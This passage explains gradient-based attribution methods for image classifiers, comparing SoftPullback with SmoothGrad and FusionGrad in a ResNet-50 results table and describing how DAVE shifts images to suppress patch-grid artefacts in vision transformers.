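For a single ReLU at $x = 0.5$ with $\tau = 1$, the softened gate gives 0.691, the same as SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$. In a deeper network the two can differ, because the shortcut assumes that units switch independently. For example, passing the output through a second ReLU doesn't change the function, since the output is already positive or zero. SmoothGrad still gives 0.691, but two softened gates give 0.691 × 0.691 = 0.478. SoftPullback is thus a modified-backward method, and its result depends on how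 the network is written.

Satkiewicz and colleagues also combined it with SmoothGrad and FusionGrad. The table gives means for ResNet-50 over 1,000 ImageNet pictures or mosaics. Focus measures whether attribution falls on the right pictures in a mosaic, and the two correlations compare attributions with the model's response when the input changes. Lower is better for infidelity and max-sensitivity, and higher is better for the rest.

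| Method | Infidelity | Focus | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity correlation | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.241 | 0.275 | 0.952 |
| Gradient in SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.331 | 0.364 | 0.639 |
| Gradient in FusionGrad | 58.5 | 0.634 | 0.344 | 0.357 | 0.855 |
| SoftPullback | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.389 | 0.420 | 0.119 |
| SoftPullback in SmoothGrad | 8.1 | 0.713 | 0.326 | 0.352 | 0.220 |
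| SoftPullback in FusionGrad | 10.1 | 0.691 | 0.306 | 0.350 | 0.362 |

SmoothGrad improved the plain gradient on all five measures, though barely on Focus, and made SoftPullback worse on all five. These losses are too large to be explained by which 1,000 pictures were chosen. FusionGrad worsened SoftPullback even more. Satkiewicz and colleagues call smoothing and pullbacks complementary, but on this network they seem to interfere with each other.

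A likely reason is that SoftPullback already includes the smoothing. For a single ReLU, wrapping the softened gate in SmoothGrad gives

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

so the noise only makes the gate softer still. If $\tau$ was already about right, any noise would overshoot. A smaller $\sigma$ might do less harm, but the best value could well be zero.

The size of SoftPullback's advantage is less certain, because infidelity depends on the scale of an attribution map as well as its pattern. Part of the drop in infidelity from 83 to 6 may come from scale alone. On the other two networks tested, VGG-11 and a vision transformer, SmoothGrad on the plain gradient had the best monotonicity correlation of all the methods.

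### Moving the picture as well

Vision transformers split an image into square patches before processing it, and their gradient maps often show the patch grid. SmoothGrad cannot average out this error because Gaussian noise doesn't move the grid, so every noisy copy shares it. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by moving the image.

DAVE first changes what it averages. In a transformer, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix or a set of gates that itself depends on the input. For a layer of the form $L(X)X$, the derivative has two parts: the effect of $L(X)$ on the input, and the effect of the input on $L$. DAVE keeps the first and drops the second, which Wróbel and colleagues consider the less stable of the two. It then rotates or shifts the picture slightly, adds Gaussian noise, computes the remaining part, and moves the resulting map back into place. With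 $W$ for the map, $T$ for the movement and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel,

$$\mathrm{DAVE}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T,\varepsilon}\Big[T^{-1}\,W\big(T(x+\varepsilon)\big)\Big] \odot x$$

Once the maps are back in place, the object lines up on every copy but the grid doesn't, so averaging weakens the grid. For example, the toy filter from *Smooth Deep Saliency* has a repeating pattern of three +1s and one −1. Averaging over shifts of zero or one pixel in each direction turns this pattern into a uniform 0.5 away from the edges of the picture.

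DAVE's Gaussian step is SmoothGrad applied to a different base method. DAVE multiplies by the clean image only after averaging, which avoids the extra curvature term that appears when SmoothGrad wraps gradient × input. The image's own edges can still show up in the map, however. Wróbel and colleagues report that DAVE's maps are more stable and precise than those of existing methods. In their example maps, the movements suppress the grid, and the noise then smooths what is left.
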